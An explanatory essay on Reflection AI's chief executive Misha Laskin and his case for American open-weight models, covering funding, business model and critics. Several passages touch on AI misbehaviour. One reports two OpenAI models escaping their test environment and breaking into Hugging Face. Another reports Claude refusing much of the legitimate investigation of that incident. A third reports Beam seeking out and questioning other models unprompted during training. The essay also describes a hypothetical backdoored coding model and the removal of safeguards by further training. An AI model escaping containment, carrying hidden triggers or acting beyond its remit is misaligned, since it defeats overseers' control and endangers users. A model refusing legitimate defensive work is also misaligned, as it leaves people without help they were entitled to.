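# Misha Laskin's case for American open-weight frontier models

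## Reflection AI's move from coding agents to open models

Misha Laskin is co-founder and chief executive of Reflection AI, a New York company that trains AI models and publishes their weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download. Since October 2025 he has argued that the United States needs open-weight frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available. The best ones come from Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, and he holds that without an American alternative, others will set the world's standard for AI. He has a large financial stake in the argument. Forlini (2026) reported in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* that Laskin put the company's valuation at $25 billion in April 2026. The company did not release its first model until October.

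Laskin had just finished a doctorate in physics when a paper on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, drew him to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and is rewarded for what works. After a postdoc at Berkeley, he joined DeepMind in 2021 and later led the work on reward models for Google's Gemini. These models score another model's answers, and they are needed because most tasks, unlike Go, have no clear win. Ioannis Antonoglou, one of AlphaGo's engineers, ran the larger effort, and in March 2024 the two left to found Reflection. Kosner's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* gives the fullest account of these years, though a friendly one, as Kosner is editorial director of Sequoia Capital, which has invested in Reflection.

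### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", which blurs the distinction between open-source and open-weight models. That distinction matters, for example, to a hospital that wants software to summarise its patients' notes.

If a hospital summarizes notes with a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's main models, it sends each note to the owner's service and gets a summary back. The weights stay with the owner, so the hospital cannot alter them, and it has to switch models if the owner withdraws this one.

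With an open-weight model, the hospital downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, so the notes never leave the building. It can also train the model further on its own records and keep the same version for as long as it likes. It still may not know what the developer trained the model on, because the developer can keep the training data and code private.

A fully open model comes with the data, code and methods as well. OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2, is the usual example. The hospital's researchers could search OLMo's training data for outdated advice on doses, remove it and retrain the model from scratch, if they could pay for the computing.

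Reflection makes open-weight models. In its first year and a half it did not make base models at all.

### Why Reflection changed course

The company spent its first year in secrecy. It went public with its plans in March 2025, with $130 million from investors, and said it would build an autonomous coding system first and then extend the approach to other computer work. Openness was not part of the pitch, and Turing Post (2026), a newsletter that later interviewed Antonoglou, found no mention of it in the announcement by Lightspeed, one of the lead investors. In July 2025 Reflection launched Asimov, an agent that reads a firm's code, design documents, chat threads and bug reports so that engineers can ask how a system works and why someone built it that way. Eight months later Asimov still had a waiting list, and Turing Post found that the sign-up link led only to an old blog post.

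Laskin and Antonoglou wanted to change how the model itself behaved, which required access to its weights, while most start-ups at the time built products on top of a closed model. Developers make a large language model in two stages. Pre-training on an enormous quantity of text produces a base model with broad but shallow abilities. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, then adapts the base model to particular tasks, data or behaviour. Reflection's founders thought the gains from ever-larger pre-training were shrinking while those from reinforcement learning had barely begun, so they planned to start with base models published by other companies and focus on post-training.

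This left Reflection dependent on companies it didn't control to keep publishing strong base models that its customers would accept.

During 2025 the supply went wrong, at least from an American point of view. DeepSeek's R1 shook the markets in January, Qwen's open weights spread everywhere, and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, pushed its Kimi models ahead of both on raw capability. Meta had been the great American publisher of open weights, but Antonoglou told Turing Post that its Llama 4 was too weak to serve as a base for reinforcement learning at scale. Meta then turned towards closed models. (It has since turned partway back: Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported that Meta published the weights of a large model called Muse Spark Open in October 2026.)

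According to Kosner, Reflection could not credibly take the obvious course of post-training a Chinese model, because its customers were going to be governments and regulated companies. Laskin said the technology Reflection had meant to rely on "no longer existed". The company therefore decided to do its own pre-training from scratch, on tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process).

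This explanation is coherent, but it has been tidied up after the fact. Kosner's list of Chinese advances includes GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai that dates from the summer of 2026 and so cannot have influenced a decision made in 2025. Kosner also writes that the customers "would turn out to be" governments and regulated enterprises, which leaves it unclear how many of them Reflection was already talking to when it made the choice. American open-weight models also still existed, since OpenAI had published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The defensible claim is Antonoglou's narrower one, that no Western company offered an open base model strong enough for what Reflection wanted to do.

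The Information reported that one of Reflection's co-founders flew to California in August 2025 to see Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who encouraged him to drop the coding tool and develop open models. The founders' version leaves Huang out. The report relies on one unnamed person familiar with the meeting. It does not contradict the founders' story about missing base models, since Huang may have raised a problem they already recognized. But by this account, the push to change course came partly from a company that sells the chips on which such models run.

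The move to open models changed Reflection's business. A coding company can sell a product, learn from its customers and improve its models as it goes. A company pre-training a frontier model has to spend for a long time before it has anything to sell, while competing with rivals that have more computing power and experience. Turing Post called the switch rational and dangerous, which seems right.

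### The October 2025 round

Reflection announced on 9 October 2025 that it had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $8 billion. De Sa-Mota (2025), summarising a New York Times report in *AI Daily*, writes that investors had valued the company at $545 million in March, according to the data provider PitchBook. Its valuation had risen nearly fifteenfold in seven months, although it had launched one coding agent and had no model of its own. S&P Global (2025) ranked the deal as the largest venture round of the month. Reflection had about 60 researchers and engineers, so the investment was about $33 million per person.

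Accounts differ over who led the round. The New York Times and SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI lands $2B at $8B valuation to expand frontier AI infrastructure* (2025) named Nvidia. Reuters did too at first, but withdrew the claim in a correction to *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI raises $2 billion in funding* (2025). Nobody disputes that Nvidia took part. The other backers included Sequoia, Lightspeed, Citigroup, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and 1789 Capital, a venture firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner.

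In its announcement, the company relied heavily on its staff's credentials. Adhimi's *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence* relays its statement that it had hired people from the teams behind Gemini, AlphaGo and ChatGPT and had built its own system for training large models. It planned to release less than the phrase "open intelligence" might suggest. Laskin told the news site TechCrunch, as Turing Post later reported, that Reflection would release its weights for public use but keep its datasets and full training pipelines largely to itself. It has done so with Beam, publishing the weights and some tools for running and customising the model, but not the complete pre-training data or the pipeline. Reflection AI's *Research* places the project in the tradition of Linux and the open protocols of the internet. The comparison with Linux is generous, because anyone can rebuild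 Linux from its source code, but an outsider cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone.

Reflection's first model was slow to arrive. At Davos in January 2026, Antonoglou said that Reflection hoped to release "the most powerful open-weight model in the world" later that year (Heath, 2026, *Inside Reflection*). Turing Post reported in March that when it asked him for a date, he said people would have to wait. By the summer, The Information was describing Reflection as falling further behind a growing list of rivals. Reflection released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, a year and a week after the funding announcement.

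### Who called it "America's DeepSeek"

Reflection was compared with DeepSeek from the start. While it was still raising the money, McLaughlin, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Reflection AI Targets $1 Billion to Take on Meta, DeepSeek* that it meant to compete with DeepSeek, Meta and the French company Mistral. On the day of the announcement, the New York Times described a bet on a Western equivalent of DeepSeek. Some investors preferred the phrase "DeepSeek of the West", which the Wall Street Journal picked up and Axios repeated in *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

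It is harder to establish whether Laskin himself used the American version. TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave the day after the announcement, attributes the label to him outright but does not quote him using it. The summary also gets names wrong, giving Antonoglou as "Janus" and 1789 Capital as "17 BD Capital", so it is weak evidence for anyone's exact words. Still, the company plainly embraced the idea behind the label. A year later, *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that Reflection bills itself as America's answer to open-source Chinese AI.

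The label meant that Reflection would take DeepSeek's role as the lab whose free weights other people build on, but not that it would copy DeepSeek's approach. DeepSeek became famous for reaching the frontier with a small team and a modest budget, while Reflection was starting with $2 billion. American export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese labs, which have had to design their algorithms around the chips they could get. TBPN Digest describes a plan for Reflection to design its algorithms around the newest chips, which it can buy. In its first year as an open-model company, Reflection did not match the pace of the Chinese labs, which were releasing models every month and sometimes every week.

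### How Reflection means to earn money

Reflection gives away its models, so it has to sell something else. Laskin named two groups of customers to TechCrunch: large companies that build on Reflection's models, and governments that want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run and control without permission from a foreign company or government.

TBPN Digest likens the plan to that of Red Hat, which made its money by selling support for Linux, which is free. Some of the firms that Reflection has in mind are satisfied with how closed models perform but want a lower price. Others have specialised data that closed models were not trained on, and want a model adapted to it. Both kinds of customer need a lot of help, because customising a model is hard even with access to the weights. Reflection would sell that help, along with tools for testing models and building agents. Laskin argued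 that OpenAI would not simply do the same because it makes its money from closed models, so open ones can never be its first priority. In his view, only a company with nothing else to sell will keep improving open models.

Reflection's weak point is that it loses control of its models' weights once they are public. It released Beam under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so a cloud company can host the model and charge for its use without paying Reflection. Governments may be steadier customers, but they buy slowly. Turing Post also expected most early spending on sovereign AI to go to data centres and cloud services, with model makers getting a smaller share.

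Reflection has begun to get some of this business. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection would supply models to the US national laboratories for a Department of Energy research programme. The company reached an agreement with the Department of War the same month. It has also signed a memorandum with the Korean group Shinsegae for a 250-megawatt data centre. None of these reports includes a revenue figure.

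### Who else gains

Nvidia has invested $800 million in Reflection. In June 2026, Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX up to $6.3 billion through 2029 to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX had bought. Some of Nvidia's investment may therefore help pay for Nvidia's own products through SpaceX. Axios noted that such arrangements have become common, with the largest AI companies now investing in, supplying and buying from one another.

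This arrangement makes Nvidia's investment a weaker sign of independent confidence than the same sum from an investor with nothing to sell, though it does not show that demand for Reflection's models is unreal. Nvidia gains whenever more organisations run models on their own hardware, and it gains more if those models suit its chips. Laskin argues that the spread of an open model also spreads the hardware it favours. He is warning about Chinese models and Huawei chips, but the argument would apply equally to American models and Nvidia chips. Nvidia also competes with Reflection. Forlini reported that Nvidia's open model, Nemotron, was the most used American model on OpenRouter when Reflection announced Beam. Reflection has joined the coalition that Nvidia formed around Nemotron.

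Laskin is under financial pressure. Reflection has raised roughly $4.6 billion, including a reported $2.5 billion in the spring of 2026. Its agreements for computing power with SpaceX and, on a smaller scale, the cloud company Nebius could together cost more than $7 billion. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Reflection doesn't have to spend the full amount. If it wants all the computing power, it will have to get the rest of the money from customers or new investors, who are more likely to pay if they believe that America needs its own open model.

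## Why Laskin says America needs its own open models

Laskin has made his case across interviews and panels between October 2025 and October 2026. His five main claims are that the open models most people build on will set a world standard; that many Western organisations cannot use Chinese open models; that owning a model is better than renting one; that a model brings with it its maker's technology, and perhaps its maker's intentions; and that Reflection can catch up. Only some of these claims are reasons to want an American model in particular.

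### The global standard

When Reflection announced its funding in October 2025, Laskin told TechCrunch that DeepSeek, Qwen and the other Chinese models were a wake-up call. If America did nothing, he said, someone else would build the "global standard of intelligence". Such a standard forms when developers pick a free model and write tools for it, others pick the same model because the tools exist, and after a few years switching takes more work than anyone wants to do. In its announcement, quoted in eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*, Reflection set the goal of open models that become "the obvious choice for users and developers worldwide".

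He has also called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and space. The comparison is clear as a call to action but describes the problem poorly, because American companies can download DeepSeek's models and profit from them, while the Soviet Union did not share its rockets. The harm Laskin has in mind is therefore dependence, which builds up slowly and which many users will welcome.

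OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and their closed models are stronger than any open one, so it isn't obvious why the standard should be an open model. Laskin addressed this on a panel that Nvidia held at its GTC conference in March 2026. *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Briski's account of the event for Nvidia, quotes him calling models "fundamental knowledge infrastructure", which "yearns for openness". Linux and the protocols of the internet fit that pattern, but Windows became the standard for office computers while Microsoft kept its code private. Laskin's case depends on AI turning out more like Linux than like Windows, and his remark on the panel expresses faith that it will more than it argues for it.

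### Companies that cannot use Chinese models

In the TechCrunch interview, Laskin also said that companies and governments often avoid Chinese models for fear of legal trouble, which leaves America and its allies at a "competitive disadvantage". The next day, on the talk show TBPN, he said that legal exposure, compliance rules and worries about data provenance keep many large companies from using DeepSeek's models, according to TBPN Digest.

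Data provenance is the record of where a model's training data came from and whether the developer could lawfully use it. If a publisher discovers that a model learned from pirated textbooks, a company that has built a product on that model may have to defend itself. Its lawyers will want answers from the developer and someone to hold responsible, and both are hard to get from a lab in Hangzhou. Reflection was in this position when it decided it could not credibly build on a Chinese base model.

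This is the least demanding part of Laskin's case. According to TBPN Digest, he thinks an American model of comparable strength would remove the obstacle immediately, without first having to outperform other models. Reflection would only need to offer the best open model that a cautious customer's lawyers will approve.

But an American maker does not by itself solve the provenance problem. Reflection keeps its training data largely private, so a customer cannot check the data behind Beam any more than the data behind DeepSeek's models. The customer does get an American company that can sign a contract and be sued in an American court, which matters a good deal to a legal department. A customer who wants to check the training data would do better with a fully open model such as OLMo.

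### Renting and owning

Laskin compares AI to housing, which has both "a rental market" and "a buying market". In the account Kosner published in mid-2026, using a closed model is like renting. The provider meters the customer's tokens and can slow the service down or raise the price. People who run open weights on their own machines are like homeowners, who can, as Laskin puts it, build the garden however they want.

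The owner gets the same privacy and freedom to customise as the hospital that uses open weights. Kosner adds that costs become more predictable because nobody charges a margin on each token, though this helps most when the model is busy. An owner also pays for idle machines, so a company that uses AI for an hour a day may find renting cheaper.

When Reflection unveiled Beam in October 2026, Laskin made the claim in its strongest form: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Strictly speaking, this is false, since OpenAI owns its closed models. But it holds for the great majority of organisations, which cannot afford to train a frontier model and have to start from somebody else's.

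Owning open weights also differs from owning a house because anyone can download the same weights, including the owner's competitors. Only what a company adds through post-training belongs to it alone. Weights also become outdated faster than houses do. OpenAI's customers can switch to its new model when it comes out, but a company that owns its weights has to wait for someone to publish a better open model and then repeat the post-training.

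None of this depends on who made the model. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers has as much control over the weights as it would with Beam.

### Trojan horses

The maker's nationality matters much more to Laskin's claim about infrastructure. Kosner reports that Laskin calls open models Trojan horses for the technology that comes with them, and uses DeepSeek's V4 as the example. Its release reportedly slipped by months while engineers reworked the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek had designed V4 partly for those chips, and it ran on them from launch.

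The worry is that a government building its first large data centre will adopt the free model and buy the chips that run it well. Its engineers will learn the software for those chips, and when the next model comes out, the easiest choice will be one that suits the equipment they already have. By then the government will depend on a foreign supplier for chips that it has to pay for and that the supplier could stop selling. A company whose data centre is already full of Nvidia chips faces much less of this pressure, so the argument applies mainly to countries that have not yet built large data centres.

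Kosner attributes a second warning to Laskin, that a state could train deceptive behaviour into a model's weights. For example, a coding model might write sound programs unless a request mentions a particular defence contractor, in which case it would leave a security hole for an intruder. Reading through the weights would not reveal this, because they are billions of numbers, and ordinary testing would miss it unless a tester happened on the trigger. Kosner cites no case of a state having done this.

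In the same passage Kosner praises open weights because an organisation can freeze a version and test it as aggressively as it likes. This is in tension with the warning about hidden behaviour. If such testing finds hidden behaviour, a careful buyer can test a Chinese model and use it. But if testing can miss it, the buyer can't clear an American model that way either, and has to trust the company that made it. Laskin's warning therefore supports American models only to the extent that testing falls short and the buyer has more reason to trust an American developer than a Chinese one. The Pentagon can easily decide that it does, but a ministry in Jakarta or Brasília might find the judgement harder.

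### Why Laskin thinks the gap can close

Laskin's case depends on open models being able to catch up with closed ones. At the GTC panel he called the belief that they must stay behind a misconception. PC Gamer quotes him as saying the lag was "just an artifact of the time", because "There's nothing fundamentally different between an open and a closed model." He expected equally capable open models within a couple of years. He had made a similar argument the previous November on the podcast Core Memory. According to the episode's description in *The Open Source AI Model For The West* (2025), his thesis is that open models can match those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that the West needs them to.

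Laskin is right about the technology, since a closed model becomes an open one when its owner publishes the weights. The difference is financial, because a closed lab earns money each time a customer uses its model and can spend it on training the next one, while an open lab gives up much of that income.

Laskin replies that only a company with nothing else to sell will keep improving open models. To compete with the Chinese labs, he relies on better chips, an advantage he expects to grow, according to TBPN Digest. His argument about incentives explains why a large closed lab might neglect open models. It doesn't explain who will pay for Reflection's, and being committed to open models doesn't ensure that the company can afford to build them.

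Seven months before Beam came out, Turing Post wrote that Reflection was asking people to believe four things at once: that open weights can catch the closed labs, that reinforcement learning will be decisive, that governments and companies will pay enough to fund frontier training, and that a start-up can delay its products while faster rivals keep releasing theirs. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be about 24 per cent. But some of Laskin's other claims don't depend on all four. For example, customers who cannot use Chinese models would benefit from a good American model even if it didn't match those of the closed labs.

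### A bank with three options

Laskin gives a large bank as an example of a buyer and argues that it should not rent "the single most important IP asset you have". Suppose a large New York bank wants an AI agent to investigate suspicious payments. The agent will read customers' account histories, and the bank would like to train it on twenty years of its own fraud cases.

The bank could use a closed American model, which is probably the most capable option and the least work. But the account histories would go to an outside company, the bill would grow with every payment the agent looks at, and the bank would have to test a replacement from scratch when the vendor retired the model. Everything Laskin says about renting applies here, though his warnings about China do not.

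The bank could instead download Chinese weights and run them on its own servers. Its records would stay in-house, it could train the model on its fraud cases, and nobody could withdraw the model. If ownership were the only concern, the bank should choose whichever model is best. But its lawyers, who worry about the training data and the regulator, might object, and so might its security staff, who worry that the agent will ignore payments to certain accounts. The argument about Huawei chips hardly matters to a New York bank, which is unlikely to buy any.

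If the bank ran American weights on the same servers, it would keep the benefits of ownership and ease its lawyers' concerns. Its security staff would still have to trust the developer, but they could visit it. The bank's remaining concern would be how much capability it gives up, which depends on whether Laskin is right that the gap can close.

Without a good American open model, the bank rents a closed one. Its "competitive disadvantage" is therefore the difference between renting a closed model and owning a Chinese one, and the bank feels it only if a competitor, perhaps in Singapore, is free to own a Chinese model. The difference may be small for a bank that needs little customisation.

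No bank will choose a weaker model to help America set the global standard, because the bank would be left with a worse model while the country got the benefit. In practice, Laskin's argument about the global standard can persuade only governments, which have to think about the national interest, and investors who hope to profit from those who do.

### Who sets the standard if the West refuses?

Two of Laskin's claims are in tension. Chinese models can't become the standard that Western organisations depend on if those organisations refuse to use them. If the models do become the standard in the West, Western organisations are using them and so aren't at the disadvantage he describes.

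The claim about the standard and the claim about disadvantage can both be true if they apply to different users. Banks, hospitals, defence contractors and government agencies refuse to use Chinese models. Capelouto and Gold describe Beam's market as Western companies and governments that "don't want to — or can't —" use them. Chinese models become the standard among everyone else, meaning start-ups, less regulated firms, and countries with no particular quarrel with Beijing. Marshall reported in October 2026 that many US companies were also adopting Chinese open models because they cost less, and Core Memory's host had remarked a year earlier that such models seemed to underlie a lot of corporate work in the country. As more US companies adopt them, the claim about the standard gets stronger, but the claim about disadvantage applies to fewer companies.

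On this reading, the two groups want different things from Reflection, which Laskin's phrasing obscures. Those who refuse Chinese models will accept the best permitted alternative, even if DeepSeek or Qwen has something stronger. Those who don't refuse will compare Beam with every Chinese model on price and quality, and will care little that it is American. Antonoglou told Turing Post that adoption is the only measure that matters, and that people "just want to use the best models out there". Reflection could build a healthy business serving banks and ministries, and satisfy its investors, but still fall short on that measure if the rest of the world kept building on Qwen. The problem that Laskin described to TechCrunch would then remain.

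### From national competition to ownership

In October 2025 Laskin talked mostly about competition between countries. He argued that the Chinese models were a wake-up call and that America had to respond. He was already making a case for ownership too, telling TBPN that open models give customers control over cost and capability, but this sounded secondary.

By the middle of 2026, the order of the arguments had changed. Kosner's profile begins the case for Reflection with renting and owning, then covers security and cost, and turns to national security and Chinese chips last. Constantin's report on Beam's launch highlighted a line about owning intelligence that didn't mention any country.

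The older argument persisted. CNBC's headline for its April 2026 interview with Laskin, recorded in AllMind's *Reflection CEO on AI race*, said that the best open models were coming from China. When Reflection AI launched Beam, it told Fortune that the model "advances the frontier for the Western open ecosystem", as Forlini reported. "Western" is broader than "American", and Laskin had used the broader idea since at least the Core Memory interview. Reflection AI's research page doesn't mention nations and describes the danger as a few companies capturing the power of superintelligence, which could describe OpenAI at least as well as DeepSeek.

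Some of the change probably reflects the audience, since Laskin was speaking once to a technology news site about a funding round and once to one of his own investors. But the market had also changed. Kosner argues that control mattered little when people mainly chatted with AI, but matters a great deal now that agents do work inside companies. Other executives had taken up the theme. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, spent much of 2026 telling companies that customers want to "own the means of production". In Sequoia Capital's *Own Your Intelligence*, the opening remarks at a 2026 event for start-ups, the speaker credits Karp, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Nvidia's Jensen Huang with supporting the idea within a few weeks, and says that companies want to "own, not rent, their weights".

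The ownership argument is also easier to sell abroad. Reflection wants customers such as Korean companies and government agencies, who have no reason to care whether America wins. Laskin told Kosner that he wanted a world "where countries have choice, where businesses have choice". But this gives buyers a reason to want open weights without yet giving them a reason to prefer American ones. The more Laskin relies on ownership, the more his case for an American model depends on legal objections to Chinese models and fear of what might come with them.

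## Where others disagree with Laskin

Leaders of the closed labs and some safety researchers worry about anyone publishing the strongest models. Others like open weights as much as Laskin does, but some of them don't care which country the models come from, and some think researchers also need the training data. A foreign government might reasonably ask how a model from New York would make its country independent.

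### Weights that nobody can recall

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Suppose a lab learns that people are using its model to plan attacks on hospital computers. If the model is closed, the lab can shut their accounts and retrain the model to refuse. If the lab has published the weights, it can fix its own copy and warn people, but every downloaded copy will keep working as before.

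A determined user can also remove the safeguards. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo this with a little more training. Özcan and colleagues add that further training can also weaken refusals by accident. This might happen to the bank that trains an agent on its fraud cases, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection, since Meta's open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence forbade it.

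The paper proposes tiered release rather than a ban. Developers would assess a model's risks first and publish the weights only if there is credible evidence that those risks are manageable. Otherwise they would withhold the weights or restrict who can have them. The paper concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but argues that waiting for it would be a serious mistake.

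Tiers need an agreed threshold, and the paper finds that none exists, so one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. One lab's restraint also achieves less when others have already published something stronger. Marshall reported that Beam trails the top Chinese models on a widely used test of agent tasks, which suggests that its release added little to what an attacker could already download. But this defence weakens as Reflection's models improve, and the company could no longer use it if it published the most powerful open model in the world, as Antonoglou hoped it would.

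The two leading closed labs made the safety argument in Washington in July 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer who releases weights can no longer cut off access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI's position was milder than the headline suggests. It has an open model of its own and wants openness within a national framework, though it has not explained how that would work. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, went much further on X, warning that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism" (quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

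Closed labs would gain from tighter scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors. The suspicion is fair, but Amodei's point about recall is true regardless of who makes it, and Reflection has accepted it in a document bearing its name.

### What Reflection's reply answers

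Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar strength, and that many outside researchers will find and fix more faults than one company's staff. It adds that closed models can fail too, and in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

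Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives a good example of how open models can help defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish between analyzing an attack and launching one. The staff then used a version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened. However, the freedom to use a model this way would also help an intruder, and GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model.

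The two sides disagree about what happens after somebody finds a fault. In ordinary open-source software, the project issues a corrected version and users install it. Reflection could do the same with Beam, and the bank would install the new weights, but a criminal who wanted to exploit the fault would keep the old ones. The reply therefore addresses faults that nobody has noticed and protects users who want to be safe, but it doesn't address misuse that is already under way.

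Much therefore depends on testing before release. A Reflection job advertisement on the recruitment site Teal seeks someone to check that every release "meets the lab's risk thresholds before it ships". Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* that the company trained a separate safety model for Beam from the same starting point as the main one, then combined the two through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. On 5 October, eleven days before Reflection published the weights, Beam was still in final red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

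Reflection AI had promised to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights, and to release the tests it had built. Deutscher's *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (2026) describes tools for measuring how customisation changes the model's safeguards, but gives no safety results. The tools help guard against accidental damage, because the bank can test its fraud agent before and after training. They don't prevent someone from removing the safeguards deliberately, and that person could even use them to check that the safeguards were gone.

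When Beam had web access during training, it also began to seek out other language models and question them, which Reflection had not set out to teach it. Pogorelec advises users to log this behaviour before they connect Beam to a network. The developer of a closed model could do that monitoring for everyone, but each organisation that runs Beam on its own machines has to do it itself.

### Does it matter that a model is Chinese?

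A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, rejects the idea of shutting out Chinese open models. Those who want restrictions, it says, typically allege threats to national security "with little to no supporting evidence" and ignore how good the models are. The commentary supports part of Laskin's case, warning that American rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries, and it names Reflection among the start-ups working on open-weight models.

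Brookings compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It says the tariffs left American drivers with higher prices and less choice, while Chinese manufacturers took over markets elsewhere. It argues that if American companies want the world to use their open models, they should make better ones. Laskin wants to do that too, so they disagree about whether a model's origin should count against it when the quality is equal.

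Grace Shao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI companies, and Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at Stanford, argue in *Has the AI race shifted* (2026) that the real contest is between open and closed models. They say export controls pushed Chinese labs into openness, because a lab short of chips can publish its weights and let foreign cloud companies run the model. Moonshot's experience fits this. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, and planned to publish the weights a week later. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that scarce chips make openness more attractive but don't fully explain it.

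A commercial motive makes the Trojan horse story less plausible but doesn't refute it, since a company can publish a model for business reasons and still face government pressure later. Shao and Graylin want Washington and Beijing to treat civilian open models as a global public good and to work together on safety guidelines and evaluation. They reason that both governments have cause to fear criminals with powerful AI, and that an arms race is very expensive. They accept that each country will keep its own national security programmes. Shared guidelines might lead to better testing before release, but they would not make released weights easier to recall.

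Laskin replies in TBPN Digest that many companies cannot use Chinese models for legal reasons, however good the models are. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, also urges caution. He says in Scientific American that organisations should be careful with models whose provenance they can't fully examine, and wonders whether some might "phone home" with users' data. Shao and Graylin have the stronger argument on that last worry. Weights are a file of numbers and cannot send anything by themselves, so data stays on a company's own servers when it runs the model there, unless it gives an agent access to the internet. Landay's caution about provenance also applies to Beam.

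Brookings and Laskin could both be right. Brookings asks whether there is good evidence of a threat, while Laskin asks whether a customer's lawyers will approve the model, which they can reject on suspicion alone. Part of Reflection's market therefore depends on opinion and regulation. If the suspicion fades, Reflection will have to win those customers on Beam's price and quality. If Washington restricts Chinese models, Reflection will gain customers without improving anything, so it has a financial interest in the policy that Brookings opposes.

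### Weights without the data

Ai2, the institute behind the fully open OLMo models, published its own statement, *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), on the same day as the July letter. Ai2 grants that open weights let people use and adapt a model and depend less on any one provider. But it argues that researchers also need the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved at stages during training) to understand why a model behaves as it does.

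Its best example concerns benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. If a model's training data includes a reworded version of an algebra problem on the test, the model may get the problem right because it has seen it before. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that such paraphrased questions can make progress look greater than it is. Other teams used OLMo models to study demographic bias in clinical uses and how models reason about drug names, which our hospital would care about. Outsiders cannot repeat the benchmark study on Beam because they don't have all 23.8 trillion tokens that Constantin reports it learned from.

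Laskin replies, correctly, that the weights are the part most people can use. Reflection pre-trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's newest chips for almost four weeks, and few people could afford to do the same even if they had the data. Brookings also thinks that users who only want to adapt a model would gain little from having more than the weights.

Ai2 and Laskin differ over what openness is for. Laskin is thinking of companies that want to build with a model, while Ai2 is thinking of researchers who want to check one. Researchers can do this without retraining the model, by searching its training data for a test question or a dangerous piece of medical advice. If they find one, everyone who uses the model benefits, including the great majority who would never have searched the data themselves.

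This weakens the July letter's defense of open weights, which compares them with open-source software, where transparency has often made programs more secure. Programmers can review software by reading its code, but researchers who have only a model's weights can't look up what it learned from. They can still test what the model does and study its internal activity, which is much more than a closed lab allows. If Reflection wants to rely on outsiders to find its models' faults, it could help them by publishing more of its training data, but rivals would read the data too. Ai2, as a non-profit, has less to lose from that.

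### Whose permission a country needs

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off a closed model. Three days after launching a model called Fable 5, Anthropic received a government directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that officials cited technologies essential to national security and disagreed with the company about a flaw that adversaries might use to get round the model's safeguards. According to Axios, the administration had threatened to block access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off its most powerful models.

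Reflection took the episode as support for its case. When it announced its deal with SpaceX, the company told Axios that "recent events" showed the importance of open source and that more nations and businesses now saw the risk of depending only on closed models.

If a Korean government agency has downloaded Beam to its own servers in Seoul, an order like the one in June would not affect the files. The agency can run the model without contacting an American server, so nobody in Washington or New York can switch it off. Beam's licence also lets a Korean cloud company offer the model to the whole country without asking Reflection. Marshall points out that under Meta's terms, by contrast, a business that earns over $20 million must strike a separate deal with Meta before it can sell Muse Spark Open as a service.

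A year later, though, Beam will be old, and the agency will want its successor. The US government stopped Anthropic from serving its customers, and it might stop Reflection, which is also American, from publishing its next weights. Reflection might also choose to keep them closed, as Meta did for a while. The agency would still have Beam, but without any fixes that Reflection had made only in the new version. It could also lose the customisation help that Reflection sells.

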